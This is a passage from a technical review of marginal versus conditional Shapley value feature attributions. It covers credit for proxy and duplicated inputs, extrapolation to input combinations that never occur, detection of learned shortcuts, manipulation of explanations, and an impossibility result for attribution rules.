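Whether this credit is a fault depends on what the analyst wants to know. Herin and colleagues accept that it can help someone decide which inputs to investigate first. An engineer who cannot measure X₁, for example, can still reduce the uncertainty about the output by measuring X₂. But Herin and colleagues count the credit as a drawback for someone trying to find out which inputs a model does not use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, similarly calls the conditional version the natural quantity for predictive importance.

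Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call this dispute the "indirect influence" debate. They place Adler and colleagues on one side, who hold that the information in an input includes whatever the other inputs reveal about it, and who would welcome credit for a proxy the model never reads. They place Merrick and Taly on the other, who find it paradoxical to credit an input that has no effect on the function. Both sides describe the arithmetic correctly. In the rent example, a high rent predicts a high score even though the model ignores rent.

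### Several copies

The defence that the credit reports information works better for the existence of the credit than for its size. Suppose that m inputs are copies of one another, and the model reads only one of them. The copies need not be identical columns. It is enough that each determines the others, as a temperature in Celsius determines the temperature in Fahrenheit. Mohseni and colleagues prove that each copy then gets

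φ = ( f(x) − E[f(X)] ) / m.

The first copy in each order reveals the output, and the rest add nothing. Each of the m copies comes first in 1/m of the orders, so each gets 1/m of the credit. If the original input scored 0.30 alone, adding two copies to the table lowers its score to 0.10, and adding nine lowers it to 0.03. The model has not changed, and each copy carries as much information about the output as the original did alone. So a small conditional score can mean that an input carries little information about the output, or that several other inputs carry the same information.

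The 1/m rule assumes that the copies are the only inputs that matter. Kumar and colleagues work out what happens when there is another input, A, as well as B and its exact copy C. Write Δ(A | B) for what A adds to the value when B is already known, and Δ(A) for what it adds when nothing is. Without the copy, A gets

½ Δ(A) + ½ Δ(A | B),

and with the copy it gets

⅓ Δ(A) + ⅔ Δ(A | B).

A now arrives after B or its copy C in two thirds of the orders, whereas it arrived after B in half of them before. A's score changes unless A adds the same amount whether or not B or C arrives before it. B and C each get ⅓ Δ(B) + ⅙ Δ(B | A).

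Two coin models show that the change can go either way. Coins A and B are fair and independent, and both have come up 1. The OR model returns 1 if at least one coin is 1, and the AND model returns 1 only if both are.

| | A | B | Copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, no copy | 1/8 | 1/8 | |
| OR, with the copy | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| AND, no copy | 3/8 | 3/8 | |
| AND, with the copy | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

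In the OR model, A loses a third of its score even though only B was copied, and B and its copy together get more than B had before. In the AND model, A gains and the pair gets less than B had. An auditor therefore cannot undo the effect of a copy by adding B's score to its copy's. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the scores depend on which columns the analyst counts as players, even when the function gives the same output for every case that occurs.

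Duplicates of this kind occur easily. *What makes you unique?* (2021) studies a related game, in which the Shapley value measures how much each column of a table helps single out a record, and finds the same weights of 1/3 and 1/6 for a duplicated column. Its examples are a column accidentally pasted in twice and, more plausibly, email addresses and mobile phone numbers in transaction data, which match almost one to one.

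### Signs that change with the data

The sign of an unread input's credit also depends on the population. Suppose a model returns 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else, half of all applicants own their homes, and the table also records whether an applicant lives outside the city. In one region, 80 per cent of applicants from outside the city are homeowners, so the two-input formula gives living outside the city a credit of (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.15. In another region, only 30 per cent of them are homeowners, so the credit is (0.3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.10.

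The model gives a homeowner from outside the city the same output in both regions. Conditional attribution gives home ownership 0.35 in the first region and 0.60 in the second, while marginal attribution gives it the full 0.50 in both. Mohseni and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible for any input the model doesn't read, if its relationship with the input the model does read changes direction between two datasets. In the linear example, the credit for rent changes sign when ρ does.

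Each sign is correct for its own region, but a reader would be wrong to take it as the direction in which the input pushes the model's output. Similarly, an auditor who recomputes conditional scores on newer data may find that an input that seemed to help applicants now seems to hurt them, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Seven unread inputs in a diabetes model

Sundararajan and Najmi found that conditional Shapley attributions gave credit to inputs that a model trained on real data never read. They fitted the model to the records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress within a year. The ten inputs were age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements. They used Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. Only three inputs kept non-zero coefficients: body mass index (399), the fifth blood measurement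 (291) and blood pressure (4.9). The model explained 35 per cent of the variance. The conditional version assigned non-zero attributions to the other seven inputs, although the model does not read them. A version that replaces left-out inputs with fixed reference values gave all seven zero.

Correlation is only part of the reason. To estimate the conditional expectations, Sundararajan and Najmi averaged the model's output over the training patients whose values exactly matched those of the patient in question. In a small dataset with finely measured inputs, that patient may be the only match. If each of a patient's ten values is unique in the data, any one of them is enough to identify the patient and therefore the model's output. The ten inputs then act as copies of one another, so each gets a tenth of the total credit, even an input that is statistically independent of everything the model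 reads. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a little noise to the data would produce this result for every patient.

They also tried a looser rule that counted patients as matching if their values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other. The scores changed with this threshold, which they saw no clear way to choose. So the study shows how readily a conditional estimate credits inputs the model never reads, but it does not separate credit due to real correlations from credit due to having too few patients.

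### Simulations with a known answer

Sampling error of that kind matters less when the experimenter knows the distribution of the inputs. Janzing and colleagues simulated linear models with normally distributed, correlated inputs. The model ignored one of three inputs in one set-up and three of ten in another. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew new coefficients, correlations and a new case to explain, and sampled the left-out inputs from the correct conditional distribution. They compared the conditional and marginal versions with a target, each input's coefficient times its distance from its average. The marginal version was especially precise for the unread inputs, whose target is zero.

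They ran a similar test on real smartphone sensor data, with 10,299 records of 561 inputs each. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four inputs at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. Here they had to estimate the conditional distribution from the data by giving more weight to records close to the one under study. They present the errors from both tests as histograms and conclude that the marginal version is the better choice.

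That conclusion depends on the target. For a linear model, the target is the marginal attribution, so the marginal version had to match it apart from sampling error. The conditional version had to differ from it whenever the inputs were correlated, because it divides the total differently. The simulations show that the two versions differ in practice and not only in constructed examples. They cannot show which version is right, so Janzing and colleagues rely on their causal argument for that.

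### Copies in malware detectors

Mohseni and colleagues tested the 1/m rule on programs that detect malicious Windows files. These detectors use measurements of a file, such as how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look and which text strings the file contains. Many of these measurements can change together. For example, packing a program compresses or encrypts its code, which changes both the byte counts and the apparent randomness. In two of their three datasets, the measurements of byte counts, strings and randomness formed a correlated cluster, so credit for unread inputs is a realistic concern in this field.

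Mohseni and colleagues used EMBER-2018, a public dataset of this kind, and two detectors built from decision trees with the software packages LightGBM and XGBoost. Both detectors had a 0.99 probability of ranking a random malicious file above a random harmless one. The researchers then added exact copies of some inputs. With LightGBM and 20 pairs of originals and copies, the originals' total attribution fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5 per cent. The rule for m = 2 predicts 50 per cent. Accuracy did not change. They present the result as confirming the rule and say that the detector stayed fixed throughout.

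Several details suggest that they in fact retrained the detectors with the copies included. When they raised the number of copies to as many as 100 per group of inputs, the loss of credit with LightGBM settled between 40 and 50 per cent, whereas under the 1/m rule the original's credit would keep shrinking with each copy. Their explanation is that further copies "enter few or no splits", a split being a point where a tree branches on the value of an input. With XGBoost the average loss was 37.9 per cent and the median 28.9, though some groups of inputs lost more than 80 per cent and a few originals gained credit. They attribute this to how XGBoost breaks ties between identical columns when it chooses its splits. Both explanations require the copies to be present during training, because that is when trees choose their splits. A detector trained before the copies existed would have no splits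 on them, and there would be no need to check that its accuracy had survived.

The totals support the same conclusion. By symmetry, exact copies must get the same conditional scores as their originals, but the copies received 2.262 in total and the originals 2.061, a difference of almost 10 per cent. Mohseni and colleagues do not name the program that computed the scores. If it was the usual fast method for trees, the fact that the copies got any credit also suggests retraining. Kumar and colleagues explain that this method gives no credit to inputs that are absent from the trees, because the trees hold no information about how those inputs are distributed.

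If a retrained detector splits on a copy, it reads the copy. Changing the copy's value while leaving the original alone can then change the output, and the marginal version would also give the copy credit. In that case, the 49.5 per cent loss comes at least partly from a real change in what the detector relies on. This is still a practical problem for an auditor, since a detector can spread its reliance over duplicate columns until each looks unimportant. But it is a different problem from credit for unread inputs, which the experiment does not isolate.

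The 1/m rule follows from the proof, so it does not need the experiment. A cleaner test of the software would keep the original detector, add copied columns that it ignores, and estimate the conditional expectations from the joint distribution of all the columns. Each original and its copy should then get the same score, and any gap would measure the estimation error.

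## Marginal credit from input combinations that never occur

The marginal version gives zero credit to inputs the model doesn't read because it ignores how the known inputs relate to the ones left out. For example, if only an applicant's high rent is known, the marginal version combines it with the incomes of randomly chosen people, some of whom earn less than that rent. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives a starker example. If a model's inputs include both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

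Mohseni and colleagues prove that the mixed cases follow a different distribution from the real ones whenever the known and left-out inputs are dependent. But a query is off-support only if the dependence rules a combination out altogether. In the earlier example of two inputs that agree 80 per cent of the time, every combination occurs, and mixing only raises the share of disagreements from 20 to 50 per cent. Mohseni and colleagues say that no real program file would look like the mixtures used to explain malware detectors, but they measured how strongly groups of file measurements depend on one another, not how many mixtures are impossible. Still, a combination that is possible but missing from the training data causes much the same problem.

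*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant that draws each left-out input separately. This also breaks the correlations among the left-out inputs, which makes the problem worse. The analysts in its study still rated this variant the clearest.

Training adjusts a model so that its outputs fit the cases in the data. It does not test the model's outputs for input combinations that are absent from the data, so those outputs depend on the type of model and on chance details of the fitting process.

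### Three models that agree on every real case

In the earlier example, X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and both are 1 in half of all cases and 0 in the other half. The models X₁, X₂ and X₁ + 10(X₁ − X₂) give the same predictions in every real case, because X₁ − X₂ is then zero. They differ only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. The table shows their outputs at those two points and the attributions to the two inputs at (1, 1).

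| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| X₂ | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| X₁ + 10(X₁ − X₂) | 11 | −10 | 5.5, −5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

For the third model, the average prediction is 0.5. When only the first input is known to be 1, the marginal rule averages the outputs at (1, 1) and (1, 0), which are 1 and 11, to get 6. When only the second is known to be 1, it averages 1 and −10 to get −4.5. So the first input adds 5.5 in either order, and the second adds −5. With 1,000 in place of 10, the attributions would be 500.5 and −500, even though every prediction for input combinations that occur would still be 0 or 1.

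Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, give a similar example in which one quantity appears in two units, so X₁ = 2X₂. The models 10X₁ + X₂ and X₁ + 19X₂ then both equal 21X₂. If both inputs average zero, the marginal attributions at (2, 1) are 20 and 1 for the first model and 2 and 19 for the second. Zhao and colleagues count this as an error because the two inputs carry the same information and should get equal credit. But each pair of scores correctly describes its own function, since raising X₁ by one while holding X₂ fixed adds 10 to the first model's output and 1 to the second's.

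Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* that the same thing can happen whenever the inputs obey a fixed relationship. Many different functions then agree on all the data. The conditional version gives them all the same scores because it never runs the model on input combinations that don't occur. The marginal version does, so it can give them different scores, but a model's owner can also exploit those runs to make an explanation misleading.

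### Credit for an input that never affects a real prediction

In the next example, the marginal version credits an input that makes no difference to any real case. Let X₁ and X₂ be equal as before, let X₃ be an independent fair coin flip recorded as 0 or 1, and let the model be

f = X₁ + (X₁ − X₂)² X₃.

In real cases the squared term is zero, so the output equals X₁. X₃ therefore adds no information to any coalition, and its conditional score is zero.

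At (1, 1, 1), learning X₃ changes the average output only when exactly one of the other inputs is known. If neither is known, the marginal rule takes both from the same random case, so they are equal and X₃ has no effect. They are also equal if both are known. If only one is known, X₁ and X₂ differ in half of the combinations, and in those the model adds X₃. Because X₃ is 1 and its average is 1/2, learning it then raises the expected output by 1/4. X₃ comes between the other two in two of the six orders, so its marginal score is 2/6 × 1/4 = 1/12. X₁ gets 11/24 and X₂ gets −1/24.

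The function reads X₃, but nobody's prediction would change if only their X₃ changed. So a non-zero marginal score doesn't guarantee that the model relies on the input in even one case that occurs.

### What trained models do outside their data

Ordinary training can produce functions with the same fault as these contrived formulas. Hooker and Mentch studied two older tools, permutation importance and partial dependence. Permutation importance shuffles one input's column and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. Partial dependence sets one input to a chosen value in every row and averages the outputs. The marginal version values a coalition of one input the same way.

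In the main simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs had a weight of 1. When the inputs were independent, linear models, random forests and neural networks all ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still ranked the inputs correctly, but the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three with the same weight, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2.

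A smaller simulation by Hooker and Mentch shows why. The outcome was X₁ plus noise, and X₂ was correlated with X₁ but had no effect of its own. They trained random forests on 200 cases at a time. Where there were data, the forests' predictions correctly changed with X₁ and hardly at all with X₂. In the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low, the predictions changed with both. A forest averages many decision trees, and each tree fills an empty corner with outcomes from nearby data. Some trees used outcomes from cases where both inputs were high, and others from cases where both were low. Neural networks failed differently. Their predictions varied more from one trained network to the next at points farther from the data. The final version of the work is *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021).

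Hooker and Mentch call the resulting scores misleading, which is true if the scores are meant to explain what produces the outcome. But an auditor wants to know about the forest, and the forest does use X₂ in the corners. Their suggested remedies include retraining the model without the input and drawing replacement values that fit the other inputs. On hourly bicycle-rental data, temperature looked important when they shuffled it and kept the same forest, but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after shuffling. Retraining tests whether a forest can predict well without temperature, but it doesn't measure how much the original forest relied on it.

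Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, measured the effect on SHAP scores. They fitted a linear regression with interaction terms, which multiply pairs of inputs, to the Boston Housing data. It explained about 92 per cent of the variance in the test data. For a house worth 8.8, in thousands of dollars, it predicted 6.0, but the property-tax rate got a score of 448. One of the mixtures behind this score had a predicted price of −1,000. Scores for access to highways, which is strongly correlated with the tax rate in these data, went as low as about −400. As in the example with 5.5 and −5, large credits of opposite sign added up to an ordinary prediction.

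Extrapolation had little effect on their neural network and random forest. A forest's predictions are averages of training outcomes, so they stay within the range of those outcomes, whereas products of inputs can grow very large. The size of the problem therefore depends on the type of model as well as the correlations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that Aas, Jullum and Løland oppose marginal scores in risk management because of such implausibly large values.

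### Near-identical models with very different scores

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove that if two models' predictions differ by a given root-mean-square amount on the data, their full lists of conditional Shapley scores differ by no more than that amount. Marginal scores have no such limit when mixing input values from different data points puts far more weight on some region than the data do.

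In one of their examples, X₁ and X₂ are two readings of the same standard normal quantity, each with a small independent error. If the errors have a standard deviation of δ, the model is

f = (X₁ − X₂)/√δ.

With δ = 0.01, the model multiplies the difference between the readings by 10. The readings are nearly equal, so the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.14. But the marginal attributions are 10X₁ and −10X₂, each with a standard deviation of about 10. As δ shrinks, the predictions approach zero and the marginal attributions grow without limit. The conditional attributions must shrink along with the predictions.

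If the data never enter some region of the input space, a model's predictions on the data do not determine its marginal scores. Miroshnikov and colleagues take a model that returns 1 in such a region and 0 elsewhere. It gives every real case the same prediction as a model that always returns 0, but some of its marginal attributions are not zero.

Whether this counts as instability depends on how one measures the distance between models. Miroshnikov and colleagues also prove that marginal scores change only in proportion to changes in the model if the measure of distance includes the mixed cases. The jumps therefore reflect real differences between models, but on input combinations that never occur in the data. This is awkward for lenders in the United States, who must give reasons when they refuse credit and who periodically retrain their models. After retraining, a lender could refuse the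 same people but cite different inputs as the reasons. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that rankings of inputs were unstable under retraining in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

### Explanations checked against a known answer

Frye and colleagues tested marginal and conditional attributions on 10,000 synthetic cases, each with 20 inputs and a known reason for the output. In a normal case, all 20 inputs were noisy readings of the same hidden value. In the outliers, which made up 1 per cent, the first five inputs were readings of its opposite. A forest-based detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation should have given the five highest scores to those five inputs. Marginal attributions failed this test far more often than conditional ones did. They failed for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level.

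Mixing one case's readings with another's often combines readings of opposite values. Such a combination is an outlier by the rule that generated the data, so the detector flagged it correctly. The fault lies in the comparison, because someone who asks why a case is unusual wants to compare it with normal cases, and the marginal version compares it with many artificial outliers. Frye and colleagues instead blame uncontrolled behaviour of the model off-support.

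In a second test, they averaged each input's scores for the correct label over a whole dataset, so that the result could be read as that input's share of the model's accuracy. The two inputs could stand for disease severity and treatment intensity. Patients with more severe disease got more treatment and died more often, but at any given severity, treatment lowered the risk of death by ten percentage points. The marginal version gave treatment a negative share of the accuracy, while the conditional version gave it a positive share.

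Treatment lowers the model's risk estimate for treated patients, who die more often than others because they are sicker. Taken separately from severity, treatment therefore moves the estimate away from the actual outcome on average. This is enough to explain the negative share, without any strange behaviour off-support. The marginal score describes this effect correctly, but it is a poor measure of what the input contributes to accuracy. Frye and colleagues also found a large negative share in a network that estimated the age of abalone from closely correlated weights and lengths.

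### Shortcuts learned from spurious correlations

A shortcut is an input that predicts the right answer in the training data without any real connection to it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, unaware that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images. If the tag and the signs of disease always occur together in training, they are like X₁ and X₂ above. The fitted model may rely on the signs of disease, the tag or some combination, and its accuracy on similar data won't show which.

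Marginal scores depend on how training happened to divide the weight between correlated inputs, and in a linear regression this can produce large credits of opposite sign. If two standardised inputs have correlation ρ, the random error in each fitted weight is 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as large as for independent inputs, or about seven times as large when ρ is 0.99. The two errors have correlation −ρ, so if the genuine cause gets too much weight, the shortcut usually gets too little, and its weight may become negative. A case in which both inputs are above average then gets a positive score for one and a negative score for the other. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports such pairs in practice and recommends checking SHAP scores against the correlations between inputs.

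A near-zero marginal score for the shortcut shows only that the model hardly uses it; the predictions may still be related to it. The model X₁ gives X₂ a score of zero, yet its prediction equals X₂ in every real case. Frye and colleagues found something similar with census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then altered it to depend less on recorded sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 per cent of people. Its overall marginal score for sex was zero, whereas the conditional scores were similar for both networks. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal scores can hide a bias. The marginal scores correctly show that the second network no longer used the recorded value, but they don't show that the pattern of decisions had hardly changed.

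Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people find shortcuts they don't already suspect. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the added signal, they put the signal into other images and checked whether the model assigned those images to that class. The attribution methods they tested mapped the pixels to which the output was most sensitive, and did not use Shapley values.

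When the tag was present, the maps usually highlighted it, but they also highlighted it for models that did not rely on it. On a similarity scale where two unrelated images score close to 0, the maps from these models scored between 0.41 and 0.81 against a map that marked only the tag. When the tag was absent, the maps could not highlight it. All the methods had trouble with the blur.

They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Participants who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. Among those who had been warned, only those using a method that tests for a concept named in advance clearly rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

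Later work has got better results mainly by changing the test. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used an artificial patch as a shortcut for telling sheep from cows. The model often mistook sheep without the patch for cows, and a standard pixel map of such an image could not show the cause because the patch was not there. Tracing the error to pixels in the training images revealed the cause. *Hide and Seek* (2026) measured whether the attributions to real concepts fell as a model came to rely more on an injected shortcut. Its own method passed this test on two image datasets, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 between the size of the attributions and accuracy on clean images, while none of three variants of another method passed on both. Such a fall is a sign that the model is using something else, but it doesn't show what.

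Marginal Shapley values for tabular data do slightly better, because the absence of a tag is itself an input value and can receive a score, though that score may be tiny. If a tag adds 0.6 to a linear model's output and appears in 5 per cent of cases, it gets 0.57 in a case that has it and −0.03 in a case that doesn't. An auditor who looks only at untagged cases could easily miss the model's reliance on the tag.

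*UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers for suspected cues without using attribution scores. It looks for real examples in which a cue suggests the wrong label. If the model predicts that label more often in these examples than in examples without the cue, the cue goes on to a further test with altered texts. The screening needs examples in which the cue suggests the wrong label. If the data contain none, only off-support inputs can distinguish a model that uses the cue from one that doesn't.

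### When off-support behaviour matters

The argument for off-support queries is that input combinations missing from the training data may occur later. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes underspecification, in which the same training process can produce models that do equally well in validation but behave differently in use. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) likewise assumes that a deployed model may receive data from outside the training distribution. A hospital may change its tags, a clerk may mistype a value, or an applicant may learn which input the lender rewards and change only that one. Suppose X₁ and X₂ no longer match, and a new case has the values 1 and 0. The models X₁, X₂ and X₁ + 10(X₁ − X₂) then return 1, 0 and 11. This difference could be anticipated from their marginal scores but not from their conditional scores.

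The argument is weak if the inputs will keep their present relationships. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls extrapolation "a genuine cost" when the question is which inputs carry information about the prediction in the data as they are. Some researchers have proposed compromises that restrict the marginal calculation to input combinations that occur.

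Even when change is likely, marginal scores are a crude guide to its effects. They weight each mixture by how common its two parts are separately, not by how likely the combination is to arise in use. If a model takes sex and pregnancy as inputs, a record of a pregnant man could appear through a data-entry error, but far less often than its weight in the marginal scores implies. The −5 for X₂ in the third model is the same whether the relationship between the two inputs will end next month or can never end. An auditor who expects a particular change can run the model on the changed cases.

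## The argument over which version measures reliance

The conditional version credits inputs the model never reads, while the marginal version gives credit for outputs on cases that never occur. Janzing and colleagues favor the marginal version. They argue that reliance is a matter of cause and effect, and that only this version measures an input's effect on the output.

### The causal argument

Their case has three premises and a conclusion:

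1. The values that go into a program cause its output.
2. How much the output depends on an input is a question about what would happen if someone changed that input.
3. Setting one of the program's inputs by hand leaves its other inputs as they were.
4. Therefore the left-out inputs should keep their usual joint distribution, whatever the values of the known inputs.

In symbols, where "do" again means setting by hand,

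E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. Conditioning answers a different question. A high rent is a sign of a high income, but typing a high rent into the application form changes nobody's income.

A program's inputs clearly cause its output, but someone has to decide where the program begins. Suppose an insurer's system asks for height and weight, calculates the body mass index, and passes all three numbers to a fitted model. An auditor studying the fitted model treats the index as an input and can change it while leaving height and weight alone. If the auditor is studying the whole system, the index is not an input, and its effect counts towards height and weight. Both choices are legitimate, but they give different marginal scores.

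Dependence is a causal question because of what reliance means. This favours the marginal value function over the conditional one, but it does not follow that the marginal score is a good summary of the causal facts. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for sufficiently rich classes of models, linear attribution methods whose scores add up cannot reliably show how the output would respond to changes in an input, even close to the case under study. Kumar and colleagues also find the Shapley value of limited use for models whose inputs interact, even when the inputs are independent and the marginal and conditional versions coincide.

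The claim that the other inputs stay as they were depends on a distinction that Janzing and colleagues explicitly draw between an applicant's true income and the number in the income field. True income may affect true rent, but the number in the income field affects only the output. If someone edits that number, it no longer depends on the applicant's true income, and the rent field keeps its value. An auditor therefore needs no theory of how income and rent influence each other, and can carry out the intervention by editing a record and running the program again.

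This answer concerns only the program, however. An applicant who gets a pay rise may move to a more expensive flat, and both fields will change. Causal Shapley values model such effects among the real-world features. They therefore don't separate those features from the program's inputs, and they measure something different.

The conclusion goes a little further than the premises support. The premises require that the values filled in for the left-out inputs not depend on the known ones, but they don't determine which distribution those values should come from. A uniform distribution or a single reference value would also give zero credit to every input the model doesn't read. Using the population's distribution makes the scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and the average prediction, which is convenient but has nothing to do with causation.

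### Does conditioning treat correlation as causation?

Rozenfeld extends the argument to attack the conditional version. The earlier applicant with a high rent scored 10 points above average under a model that reads only income. If income causes rent, a causal Shapley value counts only the order in which income comes first, which gives 10 points to income and none to rent. If rent causes income, only the opposite order counts, which gives 12 points to rent and −2 to income. The average is 4 for income and 6 for rent, which are exactly the conditional Shapley values. Rozenfeld concludes that conditioning adds an invented causal link in each direction and averages the results. He demonstrates this for two inputs and says it holds for any number.

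The arithmetic is right, but with two players every Shapley value is an average over two orders. The result shows what someone would have to believe to read conditional scores as causal effects, but not that everyone who computes them believes it. Seeing the rent first raises the best forecast of this applicant's score by 12 points, and that statement needs no causal assumption. Rozenfeld also assumes that explainability is ultimately about causality. His premise and conclusion hold for an audit of reliance, but not for an analyst who wants to forecast the output from partial information.

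Rozenfeld also calls the marginal version's difficulties practical, because they come from sparse data or from models that extrapolate badly, and he expects at least partial remedies. That is too optimistic when a combination of inputs is impossible, as in his own example of a driver's licence held by someone under 16. Collecting more data will not supply such people, and there is no correct output for a better model to predict.

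### The case for staying with real cases

Aas, Jullum and Løland treat mixing unrelated values as an error to reduce. They estimate the distribution of the left-out inputs given the known ones, using a normal distribution, the more flexible Gaussian copula, or reweighted data, and then draw values from that estimate. Janzing and colleagues cite this work as an example of the "improvement" to SHAP that they want to prevent.

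*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) raises the same objection about census records, where mixing values from different records can list one person as both "never married" and "husband". On this view, a model's owner trains and uses it on records that occur, so its outputs for other records are not part of what it does.

Frye and colleagues also argue that if the other inputs determine an applicant's recorded gender exactly, a model's owner can replace gender in the formula with a calculation that recovers it from those inputs. The marginal score for gender then falls to zero, although every real applicant gets the same decision as before. They conclude that conditional scores measure dependence on the information in an input, whereas marginal scores depend on how someone happened to write the model.

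Frye and colleagues support this with an experiment on survey data about drug use. A random forest used people's answers about ten other drugs to predict whether they had taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten inputs and calculated how much accuracy each input added on average. The results agreed with the conditional scores of the original forest. This is expected for an accurate model, because as its outputs approach the true probabilities, the conditional v(S) approaches the probability of the outcome given the inputs in S, whatever formula the model uses. The experiment is good evidence that conditional scores can show which inputs predict an outcome, but it isn't evidence about reliance, because each retrained forest is a different model.

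The argument from real cases is strong as an argument about the pattern of decisions but weaker as one about reliance. When two inputs always match, changing only one creates an impossible case, so anyone who refuses to consider impossible cases also gives up asking which input the model relies on. The original and rewritten models do differ in this respect. If a clerk records an applicant's gender wrongly, the original model may change its decision, while the rewritten one will not.

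Conditional scores are not entirely safe from manipulation either. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a network on census data in which they had made income depend partly on sex. They then changed how the network behaved on inputs unlike the data, while leaving over 99 per cent of its test predictions unchanged. The marginal score for sex turned negative, and two estimates of the conditional score fell by more than half, though for one of these they had altered the network that estimates the conditional averages. Manipulation is also possible in principle, because the limit that Miroshnikov and colleagues prove for conditional scores holds on average over the data, so the scores of an unusual case can still change a lot.

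### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) recommends the marginal version for explaining a particular model and the conditional version for learning about the world. Its first example uses health-survey records of 25,535 people. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and did not use body mass index. Marginal attribution gave body mass index zero credit, while conditional attribution gave it some and reduced the scores of the other inputs.

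Their example of being true to the model is credit risk. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs once by marginal and once by conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten inputs with their averages, following each ranking. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

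This outcome was certain in advance. The log odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the inputs, so an input's marginal score is exactly how much the log odds change when someone sets that input to its average, and no ranking could have done better. As in the causal argument, the test changes one field while holding the rest fixed. It confirms that marginal scores describe the program, but it doesn't show that real applicants could follow the advice, since their other circumstances might change too.

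The biology example gives the opposite result. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes' activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. Down to any position in the list, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal one, and both did better than chance. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. If it drops one of the 40, the marginal version gives that gene zero, but the conditional version gives it some of the credit from the gene that Lasso kept.

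Replacing Lasso with Elastic Net, a related model that spreads weight over correlated inputs, had much the same effect. The marginal version then found more of the true genes. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. So a researcher who wants credit shared among correlated genes can change the model instead of the attribution method.

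The distinction is useful, but "true to the data" overstates what conditional scores show, because they still explain a model's output, not the outcome it predicts. Suppose two inputs are independent coin flips, the outcome equals the second, and a bad model returns the first. The conditional version gives all the credit to the first input and none to the one that determines the outcome, so its scores describe the world only as well as the model does. An audit aims to explain a model, and Chen and colleagues consider the marginal version the best choice for most applications with that aim.

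Researchers still have not settled on one version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and sets the marginal one aside, while other work from the same year starts from the marginal version.

### Three conditions that no rule can meet

Better estimates will not end the dispute, because the two sides want properties that conflict. An auditor might reasonably ask for three things:

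- **Zero for unread inputs.** An input the model never reads scores zero.
- **Equal scores for agreeing models.** Two models that give the same output in every real case get the same scores.
- **The full sum.** The scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)].

Suppose X₁ = X₂ in all the data, and compare the models f = x₁ and g = x₂. Since f does not read X₂, that input scores zero, and X₁ must get the full x₁ − E[X₁]. Since g does not read X₁, X₁ scores zero. But f and g agree on all the data, so X₁ must have the same score for both. This requires

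x₁ − E[X₁] = 0,

which is false whenever x₁ differs from its average. If X₁ is a fair coin flip that came up 1, the three conditions together imply that 1/2 = 0.

The proof does not use coalitions, so it applies to every attribution method, not only Shapley values. It also does not need exact copies, only two models that share no inputs and agree on all the data. At least one of the models then ignores each input, so every input must score zero for both models, and the scores cannot add up to the required total.

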